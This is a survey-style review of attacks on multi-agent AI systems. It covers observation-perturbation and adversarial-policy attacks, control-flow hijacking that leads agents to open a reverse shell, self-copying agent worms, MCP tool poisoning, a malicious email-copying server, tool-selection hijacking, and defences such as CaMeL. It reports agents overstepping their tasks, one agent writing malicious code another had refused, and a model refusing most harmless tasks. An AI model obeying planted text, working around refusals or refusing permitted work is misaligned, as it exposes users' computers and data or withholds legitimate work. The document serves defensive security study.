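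The controlled agent has to learn which of its actions change the others' behaviour. A common measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. If a is the attacker's action and v is a victim's next action, it equals

I(a; v) = H(v) − H(v|a),

where H(v) is the uncertainty about v when a is unknown, and H(v|a) is what remains once a is known. Both take the current state and the victims' current actions as given.

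Li and colleagues argue that this measure misdirects an attacker. Suppose a victim robot always turns left if the attacker's robot stands still, but turns left or right with equal probability if the attacker's robot drives in circles. An attacker who always drives in circles causes the most confusion, and H(v) is 1 bit. But the attacker's action doesn't help predict the victim's turn, so H(v|a) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. An attacker who chooses between the two actions with equal probability scores higher, 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits, even though the victim is confused only half the time. Subtracting H(v|a) rewards the attacker for making the victim predictable, which it can do by adapting to the victim instead of misleading it.

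Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term and keep H(v), which measures influence in only one direction. In the example, constant circling now scores 1 bit and random switching scores 0.81 bits.

A confused team can still succeed by luck, so the finished method trains the attacker to cause specific mistakes. During training, a second learning agent sees the whole environment and proposes a harmful action for each victim. The attacker earns extra reward when the victims' predicted next actions, averaged over the actions the attacker might take, are close to these proposals. The second agent learns by trial and error which mistakes the attacker can cause. After training, the attacker acts on its own observations without the second agent.

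The method did better than four earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle, the misled units reached the enemy in two separate groups and spread their fire over several targets instead of destroying them one at a time. Li and colleagues also tested the method on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the older attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the rest gathered as usual. Under the new one, the compromised robot lured another away, but the remaining eight still gathered. The difference in the attacker's score was statistically significant over ten runs.

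Li and colleagues call the attack black-box because it doesn't use the victims' weights, but it does use a simulator containing the victims, in which the attacker can see the full state and receives a reward for the damage it does. The manufacturer of a warehouse's robots would have such a simulator, and a customer who bought the same model might too, but an intruder who hijacks one of the robots wouldn't automatically have one.

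### Partial control, and victims that are still learning

An attacker may have only partial control of a single agent. Liu, Chakraborty, Sun and Huang (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model this with the same mixture of policies that Tessler and colleagues use for an adversary who sometimes takes over. They apply the mixture to the victim's opponent, which follows the attacker's policy with probability ε at each step, and leave the victim's own actions unchanged. With ε = 0.1, the attacker chooses about 20 of the opponent's actions in a 200-step game.

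An attacker with limited control can do less damage but may be harder to detect. An opponent that lies on the ground throughout the game is easier to spot than one that plays normally most of the time, which creates more ordinary situations. In simulated sumo contests, Liu and colleagues found attacks that won as often as earlier ones while departing less from normal play. They also proved that a form of training in which the victim and the attacker learn at different speeds converges to the victim's most robust policy. The proof goes further than the tests on KataGo, but it relies on simplifying assumptions that may not hold for large neural networks.

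A victim's policy keeps changing while it learns, and an attacker can steer those changes. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues study an attacker who controls the victim's partner during training and wants the victim to adopt a target policy. The attacker never changes the victim's actions or rewards directly. Suppose two robots share a warehouse, and one blocks the short aisle whenever the other tries to use it. The second robot will learn to take the long way round, because that is the better route with that partner.

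The attacker has to find partner behaviour that makes the target policy the victim's best response. The closer this behaviour is to what the partner would normally do, the better the attack. Sometimes no such behaviour exists. For example, if the warehouse has a second short aisle, the partner can't block both at once. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an attack is possible is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case.

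### Making agents disagree about what they see

An attacker can also interfere with the agents' sensors. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider cooperating agents that have finished training. Their attacker doesn't know the agents' policies, actions or rewards, but it can add small disturbances to the observations, which are the numbers each agent receives about its surroundings. In one version the attacker can also read the observations, while in the other, which they describe as having no access at all, it can only disturb them.

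Both attacks rely on teammates needing a consistent picture of their surroundings. If two agents must attack the weakest enemy together, a small change to the enemies' health readings can split them up by making each agent think a different enemy is weakest. This can happen even when every reading is plausible.

The attacker who can read observations first records them for a while without interfering. It then trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of the others. For n agents with observations o₁ to oₙ, the network's average error is

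J = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ)²,

where o₋ᵢ stands for the observations of every agent except i. The error is low when the agents' views fit together. During the attack, the attacker looks for disturbances that make J as large as possible without changing any number by more than a limit, ε. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the error fastest, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The resulting observations contradict each other as much as the limit allows. Andam and colleagues call this the Misalign attack.

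The attacker who can't read observations uses a fixed pattern that pushes the agents' readings apart, whatever they are observing. The pattern comes from a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. With four readings per agent, for example, one agent's readings could all go up, while another's go up, down, up and down.

Andam and colleagues tested the attacks on 22 tasks from three benchmarks, which involve collecting food, moving shelves in a warehouse, and fighting StarCraft battles. They compared the attacks with random noise and with attacks by two adversaries who knew more. One had the victims' weights, and the other had watched the victims' observations and actions and trained a model to imitate them.

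- **Food collection:** in 6 of 10 tasks, at least one of the new attacks did as much damage as the imitation attack, or more.
- **Warehouse:** both attacks came close to the imitation attack in all but one of the six tasks. The Hadamard attack always did more damage than random noise.
- **StarCraft:** Misalign was often better than the imitation attack, and in two of the six games it nearly matched the attacker who had the weights. The Hadamard attack was little better than random noise in three games.

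Misalign needed only 1,000 steps of recorded observations, and more data didn't consistently help. Misalign was less effective when the agents saw mostly different things, because one agent's observations were then harder to predict from another's.

The damage depended heavily on the size of the disturbance. In one food task, the agents took 6% longer than normal when the disturbance was limited to 0.1, but almost four times as long when the limit was 0.75. In another, the increases at the same two limits were 1% and 12%. Andam and colleagues suggest that such delays are a more realistic goal for a weak attacker than complete failure, since they make the operator use more energy and computing time.

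The study didn't test any defences or measure how easily an operator would notice the attacks. An operator has the same observations as the attacker, so they could train a similar prediction network and raise an alarm when its error jumps, because Misalign increases this error. An attacker could respond with smaller disturbances, but these would also do less harm. This check would be less useful where agents see different things, and it wouldn't help if the attacker could also change the operator's copy of the observations.

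### Choosing a victim and a mistake

Misalign spreads disagreement without aiming for any particular mistake. AdapAM, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, picks one agent at each step and tries to make it take one harmful action. It works in three stages:

1. A trained selection policy looks at the state of the environment and chooses the victim, then the action that would hurt the team most.
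2. A substitute model, trained to imitate the victim, stands in for the real policy. The attacker can examine the substitute's internals and calculate a small disturbance that would make it take the harmful action.
3. The attacker adds this disturbance to the real victim's observation. If the imitation is good enough, the real agent makes the same mistake.

With a disturbance at every step, the win rate of an eight-unit StarCraft team fell from 100% to 0%, and the win rate in a battle with 27 units fell from 94% to 28%. An older attack that disturbed all 27 units at once lowered the rate slightly further, to 23%. Training the teams to withstand attacks barely helped, and the eight-unit team still lost every game.

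Chen and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for unusual actions. Its F1 score, which falls with missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was between 0.36 and 0.71 for AdapAM and between 0.82 and 0.92 for the attack on all agents. Choosing one agent at a time makes the attack harder to detect, but the detector still often caught it in the smaller teams.

AdapAM needs much more access than Misalign. It reads actions as well as observations, and its selection policy uses the state of the whole environment and learns from the team's reward. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can fully control the chosen agent's actions while preparing the attack, though they call their setting strictly black-box.

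| Attack | What the attacker does during the attack | What it needs to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial policy** | Plays as the opponent | Many games against a fixed victim |
| **Cyclic attack on KataGo** | Makes legal moves | KataGo's network, or knowledge of the strategy |
| **Minority influence** | Runs one team member | A simulator with the victims, the full state and a reward |
| **Misalign** | Reads and disturbs several agents' observations | 1,000 steps of observations |
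| **Hadamard** | Disturbs several agents' observations | Only the format of the observations |
| **AdapAM** | Reads the state and disturbs one agent's observations at a time | Observations, actions, rewards and control of agents in training |

### Whether less access makes an attack more plausible

Andam and colleagues argue that an attack is more plausible the less access it assumes. As a rough formula, they make plausibility inversely proportional to the strength of the assumptions. By this rule, an attacker who can only disturb observations is the most plausible.

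The rule holds when one attacker's access includes all of another's. Anyone who can both read and disturb observations can also carry out an attack that only disturbs them, so at least as many people can carry out that attack as one that requires both. By the same reasoning, Misalign is at least as plausible as an attack that disturbs the same sensors but must also read the agents' actions.

An attack that doesn't require reading the agents' data may be available to only slightly more attackers than one that does. For example, if 100 intruders could alter the data that a team of robots receives, and 95 of them could also read it, only five more could carry out the attack that doesn't require reading. In digital systems, an attacker who can alter data can often read it too, because software that can change a number on its way to an agent usually handles the original number.

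The phrase "no access at all" also leaves out the hardest part of the attack. Andam and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker must somehow be present in the system and able to inject disturbances. For the Hadamard attack, it must do this to several agents at once, with a chosen change to each number. An outside attacker could shine a light at a camera or jam a radio signal without reading anything, but would find it very hard to produce such an exact pattern. Random noise is a better model of that attacker, and in half of the StarCraft games it did about as much damage as the Hadamard attack.

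The rule can't rank two attacks when neither attacker's access includes the other's. Researchers disagree about these cases. Li and colleagues consider altering an agent's observations highly impractical, and prefer an attacker who runs one member of the team. Chen and colleagues say that attackers can rarely control an agent's actions in practice, and prefer to alter observations. Each may be right about a different system. On a public road, anyone can drive a car, but few people can change the images from another car's camera. In a closed warehouse where one company owns every robot, an outsider can't add a robot, but might break into the server that sends position data to all of them.

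Detailed knowledge of a victim can also be easy to get. Andam and colleagues treat a victim's weights as valuable secrets, which they are for many commercial systems. But KataGo's weights are free to download, and Gleave and colleagues took their victims from a public collection. If we judged plausibility by counting assumptions, an attack that uses such weights would seem less plausible, although the weights may be the easiest part to get.

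A better estimate would consider the money, skill and risk of discovery that each kind of access involves, and what else the attacker could do with it. An intruder who can rewrite every robot's observations has probably broken into the robots' software, and may be able to replace their actions directly. In that case, disturbing observations is worthwhile mainly if the operator checks the actions more carefully than the sensors. The Go player who used the ring strategy on a public server, by contrast, needed only an account and some practice.

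## An attacker who can only write text that an agent reads

An attacker can publish a web page or send an email without access to anyone's system. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that this is sometimes enough to take over a user's computer. The attacker in the paper controls one web page or file and has no other way to give the agents instructions. All the agents work as their developers intended. The attack needs an agent that can run code and a user whose request leads another agent to the attacker's text. That text could also be in a forum post, an email attachment or a public code repository.

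### From an error message to a running program

The simplest version uses a file on the user's computer, such as a saved attachment:

1. The user asks the system what the file contains.
2. The manager agent passes the request to an agent that reads files.
3. The file starts with a fake error message, which claims that the only way to open the file is to run it as a program. The attacker's program follows.
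4. The reading agent reports the error to the manager.
5. The manager asks the agent that runs code to run the file.
6. The program opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the user's computer.

Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking because the planted text changes which agent acts next. A manager agent plans its next step using status reports, such as error messages and progress updates. The fake error is only text in a file, but once the agent reading the file repeats it, the manager treats it as a status report from one of its own agents. The ability to work around errors makes a manager more useful, but the attack exploits it. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks the program's authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

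The purchasing system has no agent that runs code, but an attacker could try the same approach with a payment. Suppose a stranger emails a fake bank notice that the last payment to a supplier failed and has to go to a different account. The reader summarises the email but leaves out who sent it. The manager sees what looks like a report of a failed payment and may ask the payment agent to try again. Signing the summary wouldn't help, since nobody alters it on the way.

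### How often it worked

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, MetaGPT and Crew AI, three frameworks for building teams of agents. They ran AutoGen in three modes. In Magentic-One, a manager chooses the next agent and keeps a written record of the task. In Selector, a manager chooses the next agent but keeps no such record. In Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order.

In the main test, a web page led the agents to download a file and open or run it. Each combination of system and model ran 60 times, with three fake errors and two wordings of the user's request. The researchers modified the code-running agent to record a marker instead of running the attacker's program.

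| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AutoGen, Magentic-One** | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| **AutoGen, Selector** | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| **AutoGen, Round Robin** | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| **Crew AI** | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| **MetaGPT** | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems. AutoGen's averages don't match its figures for individual models, which average 67% to 77%. The paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's averages for this attack with those for the attack that uses a local file.

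The high rates in Round Robin show that the attack doesn't depend on a manager's decision, because the code-running agent gets its turn anyway and can see part of what the other agents have done. The attack succeeded less often when a single page contained both the message and the program (19% to 22% on average in AutoGen). It succeeded somewhat more often when the page had no machine-readable text, only a picture of the text (27% to 36%).

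Triedman and colleagues also tried three texts from earlier prompt injection research, and these succeeded at most 1% of the time. They conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different kind of attack. It still counts as prompt injection, though, because the agents obey an outsider's text. The fake error worked far better than the three older texts, but this doesn't show that the systems resisted ordinary prompt injection in general.

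Later tests of planted text found much higher success rates, even against newer models. On legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. In *LivePI* (2026), Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of five models, at 10.7%, but text planted in a group chat worked on all five. These attackers had other goals, many of them easier than opening a reverse shell, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the 1%.

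### Why each agent's safety training may not help

When the user directly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never opened one. In the web page attack, systems running on GPT-4o tried to run one in 58% to 90% of attempts.

Safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse requests that look harmful. The attack divides the harm into steps that look harmless, so no agent has to agree to give a stranger control of the computer. The reading agent reports what it found, the manager handles an error, and the code-running agent receives an ordinary request to run a file.

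Some attacks succeeded even though an agent recognised the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the manager, which told it to go ahead. A manager that is trying to finish a task can treat a refusal as an obstacle, so a refusal protects the user only if it stops the whole task.

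One system was asked only to describe a harmless file. After doing so, it explored the rest of the folder, found the attacker's malicious file and ran it.

### Design choices that make the attack possible

In July 2025, Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* reproduced the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit, another framework for building agents. The security firm built several small systems, each showing how a particular design choice helps the attacker. It didn't measure success rates.

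In the first system, the agent that reads web pages can hand work directly to the agent that runs code. A malicious page can therefore reach the more powerful agent without going through the manager. Trail of Bits recommends recording where each input came from and having ordinary software, not a language model, check the chain of requests before anything runs. In the purchasing system, such a check could block any payment whose account number came only from an email.

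A second system lets the web agent save the user's preferences in memory as free text. An attacker can use one page to plant a false preference for running any code the agent finds, and a later page to supply the code. Restricting what the memory accepts could prevent the attack. For example, a weather assistant needs to remember only "Celsius" or "Fahrenheit", so it can reject everything else.

In another system, the code-running agent can create web pages, which the web agent then reads. The attacker's first program can therefore publish further instructions inside the system.

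Trail of Bits also tested a system in which a language model checks web content for malicious instructions. The attacker got past it by putting the instructions in the web address itself, after the "#" that normally marks a place on the page. The check didn't cover the address because it applied only to text from the web, and the user had pasted the address in. Trail of Bits therefore advises against attaching security checks to a single agent.

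Running code in an isolated environment, or sandbox, protects the rest of the computer but not necessarily the data. In one demonstration, a web agent reads private medical records and then a malicious page containing an unfinished program. The agent completes the program with the records and passes it to a code-running agent, which runs it and sends the records to the attacker. The attack works because the system combines private information, untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside, and removing any one of these would stop it.

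### Whether agents trust each other too much

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether a model is more likely to obey a harmful command when it comes from another agent. In three tests, 18 models received the same commands to install malicious software. In the first, the user typed the commands. In the second, an agent with terminal access found them in hidden text in a document. In the third, one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had terminal access, to run them.

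The results changed between versions of the paper. In the latest version, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the software when the user asked, 15 (83.3%) ran it after reading the document, and all 18 ran it when another agent asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 ran it when another agent asked but not after reading the document. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

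The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because it changed more than the sender. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions and return the result. It also received the command alone, while the user's message and the document surrounded the command with urgent demands that might have made a model suspicious. A better test would change only whether the sender was a user or an agent.

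The percentages are also shares of models, not of attempts. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the attack on each model, up to three times each, and called the model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model that obeyed only 10% of the time would have an 85% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 independent attempts. The success rate of the most effective version is better evidence that the two routes differ. It was 77.8% through the document and 100% through another agent.

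A follow-up with three of the models suggests that an attack's success also depends on the tool. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds. Instructions from users and documents could still get the models to put a harmful command into the tool's input. Requests from another agent failed every time, because the receiving agent extracted the network address it needed and ignored the rest. Those requests worked again when the researchers used a more flexible tool, a file search that can also start other programs.

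Other studies give reason to doubt that agents trust each other more than any other source. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Malicious instructions succeeded 43% of the time when placed in tool outputs, 31% in messages between agents and 19% in the user's input. They used different texts for each route and reported the worst result from three older models, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust either.

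An agent's rank may matter more than whether the sender is a person or a program. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent make unsafe requests of another and varied which had the higher status. Agents complied more often when they had the lower status. A manager agent normally has authority over the agents it directs, so this tendency would help an attacker whose text reaches the manager. A payment agent that refused the manager's requests would be useless, so it needs some way to tell whether a request ultimately came from the user or from a stranger's email.

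### A chat user who steers the agents behind the chatbot

The attacker may also be the user. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building and running agents. The test used a sample application that advises customers on energy use. In it, a supervisor agent directs three others that handle energy forecasts, solar panels and peak demand. The attacker could only type into the chatbot. This access is still more useful than writing a web page, because the attacker sees the replies and can try again.

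Bedrock can send every request through the supervisor, or use a router that sends simple requests directly to another agent. The attacker first sent a message that would produce different replies in the two arrangements. The attacker then asked a question too broad for any one agent, so that it would reach the supervisor in either case. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal its agents or tools, but it described in general terms what each agent could do, which was enough for the attacker to address them individually.

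The attacker could then send instructions to a chosen agent. If requests went through the supervisor, the attacker asked it to pass the text on unchanged. If there was a router, the attacker made the text look like a request in the chosen agent's field. Using these methods, Unit 42 got agents to describe their instructions, their tools and the inputs each tool needed. It also got the solar panel agent to create a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker, although the agent was supposed to create tickets only for solar panel problems it couldn't resolve automatically.

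Unit 42 ran these attacks with Bedrock's optional protections switched off and found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Switching on the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all of them. An attacker who could reword the attacks to evade the guardrail might get some past it, so Unit 42 also recommends checks inside the tools. The ticket tool, for example, could look up whether the customer was owed anything before accepting a refund request.

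### Text that copies itself

Planted text normally stops spreading when an agent leaves it out of its next message. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration of planted text that includes an instruction for each agent to copy it. The prompt also contained tasks for particular agents and a space for collecting data. For example, one agent could read the prompt on a web page, a second could add customer records to it, and a third could write code to send the records to the attacker.

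Lee and Tiwari tested the prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the message history, a prompt that didn't copy itself often failed to control more than two agents. Copying helped less when every agent saw the whole history. For data theft with more than three agents, the prompt that didn't copy itself worked better, probably because copying gave each agent an extra task that it could get wrong.

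Another experiment simulated a town of 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The malicious prompt spread from one agent to all 50 in about 11 turns, but only when it also manipulated the scores the agents used to decide which memories were important. Otherwise, it soon died out.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-copying text on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents, in an isolated network. The text first gets an agent to write it into a configuration file. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of each session, so the agent then carries out the attacker's task and passes the text on to other agents in shared chats.

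The full cycle succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. These figures include attacks using a malicious add-on package, which succeeded 82% of the time but required the attacker to publish software. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time when an infected agent shared a link to a web page and 55% when it sent the text directly.

The attacker could make up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns. On the first attempt, the success rate with Kimi K2.5 was only 22%. The test chats also had no people who might have noticed an odd request, and little other traffic to distract the agents.

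Text that agents copied directly spread through an average of three agents in a row, out of a possible five, because each model reworded it and weakened its claim to authority. A link to a web page spread through an average of 4.1 agents, because the page stayed the same. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tried to produce text that would survive rewording by having one language model write candidates, a second summarise and paraphrase them, and a third judge whether they would still work. They report that such text spread across three agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers are still fixing the problem.

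Written warnings offered only partial protection in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The strictest set of rules reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% on four of the models. Restricting which commands an agent could run blocked the attacker's task, but the agent could still save the attacker's text and infect other agents. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely because it discarded any changes to the configuration file when the session ended. None of the 82 valid configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. Public files aren't a random sample of users, but they suggest that few people use it.

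### Keeping instructions and data apart

CaMeL, a defence that Trail of Bits recommends, is meant to stop agents from treating planted text as instructions. It gives each agent two language models. The planning model receives only trusted instructions and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may use, and in what order. A second model, which has no access to tools, processes untrusted text. In the purchasing system, the reader's second model could summarise a malicious email, but the email could not add a step to the reader's program.

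Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this protection can fail when one agent sends work to another. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the information to an outsider. They then asked a system running on GPT-5.2 to send a summary of the applications to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. CaMeL kept the instruction away from the planning models of the database agent and the manager. But the manager's program put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and added the email to its program.

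The multi-CaMeL defense splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and software rejects the request if any part of the instruction depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection:

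| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, did well even without CaMeL, but this may not mean they are safe. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks succeeded against every frontier model in a large earlier test. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. A model that refuses to start a task can't carry out an attack in the middle of it.

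The defence makes agents less capable, because a planning model has to write its program before it sees the data. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL also doesn't check whether the data is true, so the payment agent could still use a false account number from an email in a transfer that was already part of its program. CaMeL can enforce rules about which data a tool may use, such as accepting account numbers only from the company's supplier records, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such rules.

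## An attacker who supplies a tool or a remote agent

An attacker who supplies a tool doesn't have to wait for an agent to find their text, as the writer of a web page does, because the agent's software puts the tool's name and description into the model's input before the agent does anything. If the agent calls the tool, the supplier also receives the inputs and writes the result, which the agent reads as a report of what happened. Suppose the company in the purchasing example gives its payment agent a currency converter. The converter's supplier can write text that the agent reads before every payment, see the amounts to be converted, and choose the exchange rate the agent receives.

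The inputs an agent sends to a tool can contain much more than the task needs. In April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison discussed a tool that adds two numbers but also accepts text. Its description contains an instruction to read a private file and put the contents in the text field. An agent that obeys sends the file to the tool's supplier.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) explains how it works. An application, such as a chat program, connects to one or more servers and requests a list of tools from each. The list contains each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that specifies its inputs. The application passes this information to the model. When the model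 chooses a tool, the application sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. A server can run on the user's computer or on the supplier's. MCP requires every tool on a server to have a different name, but two servers can use the same name, and neither a name nor a description proves who supplied the tool.

### A description that changes after approval

The model reads tool descriptions from all connected servers together, so one supplier's text can affect how an agent uses another supplier's tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to an attacker's server, which offered a tool that returned a random fact.

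1. The user sees a harmless description of the fact tool and approves it.
2. The next time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a different description, which contains instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The application doesn't tell the user about the change.
3. The user asks the agent to send someone a message.
4. The agent follows the new instructions. It replaces the recipient's number with the attacker's and adds the user's message history, which it has already loaded.
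5. The trusted WhatsApp tool sends the message.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description, and a rug pull means changing a tool after the user has come to trust it. The agent never calls the fact tool in this attack. The attacker's server only has to supply text, so running it in a sandbox wouldn't help.

The application asked the user to confirm the WhatsApp message, but the confirmation showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the message history out of sight to the right. The user approved the fact tool, the WhatsApp tool and the message, each of which looked acceptable by itself. The application never asked whether the fact tool's supplier could influence what the agent sent on WhatsApp.

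Invariant Labs showed that the attack was possible but didn't measure how often it succeeded. It also tried putting the instructions in a WhatsApp message sent to the user, with no malicious server. This got the agent to reveal the user's contacts, but only after Invariant Labs made some changes to the text. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. If so, an attacker who supplies a tool has an advantage over an outsider who can only write text.

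An application can detect a changed description by pinning it: storing a fingerprint of the approved version and asking the user to approve the description again if the fingerprint no longer matches. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to do this. Pinning doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start and the user failed to notice. A supplier of several tools can make malicious instructions harder to notice by splitting them across the tools' descriptions, as in ShareLock, an attack cited in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026).

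Keeping tools apart is a stronger defence. The purchasing company could give the currency converter to a separate agent that has no other tools and can only return a number. The converter's description would then never enter the payment agent's input. The converter's supplier could still give a false exchange rate, so the company would need to check the rate against another source.

It would also have helped if the confirmation screen had shown the whole message and warned that the number wasn't in the user's contacts. But the user would still have had to read the screen, which could only show what the agent had asked the tool to do.

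### A server that copied its users' emails

The MCP server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service. Someone outside Postmark had published it on npm, a public registry of software packages. In version 1.0.16, the publisher added a line of code that sent the attacker a blind copy of outgoing emails. The security company Koi discovered this in September 2025 and called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in actual use. Postmark says that it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published an MCP server of its own on npm.

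The postmark-mcp server turned malicious after about two days, though Koi warned that a tool can work properly for months first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September, and Paubox dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. The code that Snyk published blind-copies ordinary emails but not those written from a template, although several reports say that the server copied every email.

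The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were together leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on guesses that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, but copies already installed kept working.

The attacker in the WhatsApp demonstration controlled only a tool description and had to get the agent to misuse another tool, while the publisher of postmark-mcp controlled the code that carried out the agent's calls and didn't need to mislead the model. The agent asked for the right email to go to the right person, and the tool correctly reported that the email had been sent. The publisher's access was close to action replacement, but limited to one tool.

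Pinning the description would not have revealed the blind copy, because the description didn't mention it. A confirmation screen wouldn't have shown it either. PolicyLayer, a vendor of MCP security tools, recommends pinning the whole package, so that any change to the code requires new approval. This would have kept a company on the earlier version until someone approved the update. Pinning the package only works for a server the company runs itself, since a supplier can change the code on its own computers without anyone noticing.

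Allowing the server to connect only to Postmark wouldn't have stopped the leak, because Postmark itself delivered the copies. Postmark's delivery records listed the extra recipient, so checking them would have exposed the theft, but only after the first email had been sent.

A digital signature could have shown that the postmark-mcp package didn't come from Postmark. *AEGIS* (2026) cites proposals for signed tool definitions in MCP. A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the publisher is honest. Koi describes the package's developer as someone with many legitimate projects. That developer could have signed the malicious version too.

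### Getting an agent to choose the attacker's tool

The users of postmark-mcp chose the package themselves, but when several available tools can do the same job, the model chooses between them. An attacker can write a tool description designed to get their own tool chosen. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed such an attack, ToolHijacker, in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*.

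A system with thousands of tools can't show them all to the model. A retriever finds the few whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the user's request, and the model picks one of these. ToolHijacker's attacker can't see or query any part of this system, so the attacker writes likely requests and tests tool descriptions on an imitation of the system.

The malicious description has two parts. The first summarises what the tool does, so that the retriever will find it. The second is meant to make the model choose it. In the simpler version of the attack, one language model writes several candidates for the second part, then revises those that work best on another model. In a test on one task with GPT-4o, the retriever always found a tool whose description had only the first part, but the model chose it 5% of the time. The attack succeeded 63% of the time with only the second part and 99%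 of the time with both.

ToolHijacker succeeded between 70% and 100% of the time across eight models and two sets of tools. In the larger set, which had 9,650 genuine tools, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 85% of requests. Filters that look for unnatural text missed most of the malicious tool descriptions.

These models are now old, but *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) found that ToolHijacker still succeeded 81% and 89% of the time on two benchmarks with GPT-5. However, its tool descriptions contained blunt commands to choose the tool, so a language model asked to look for malicious descriptions caught 85% of them.

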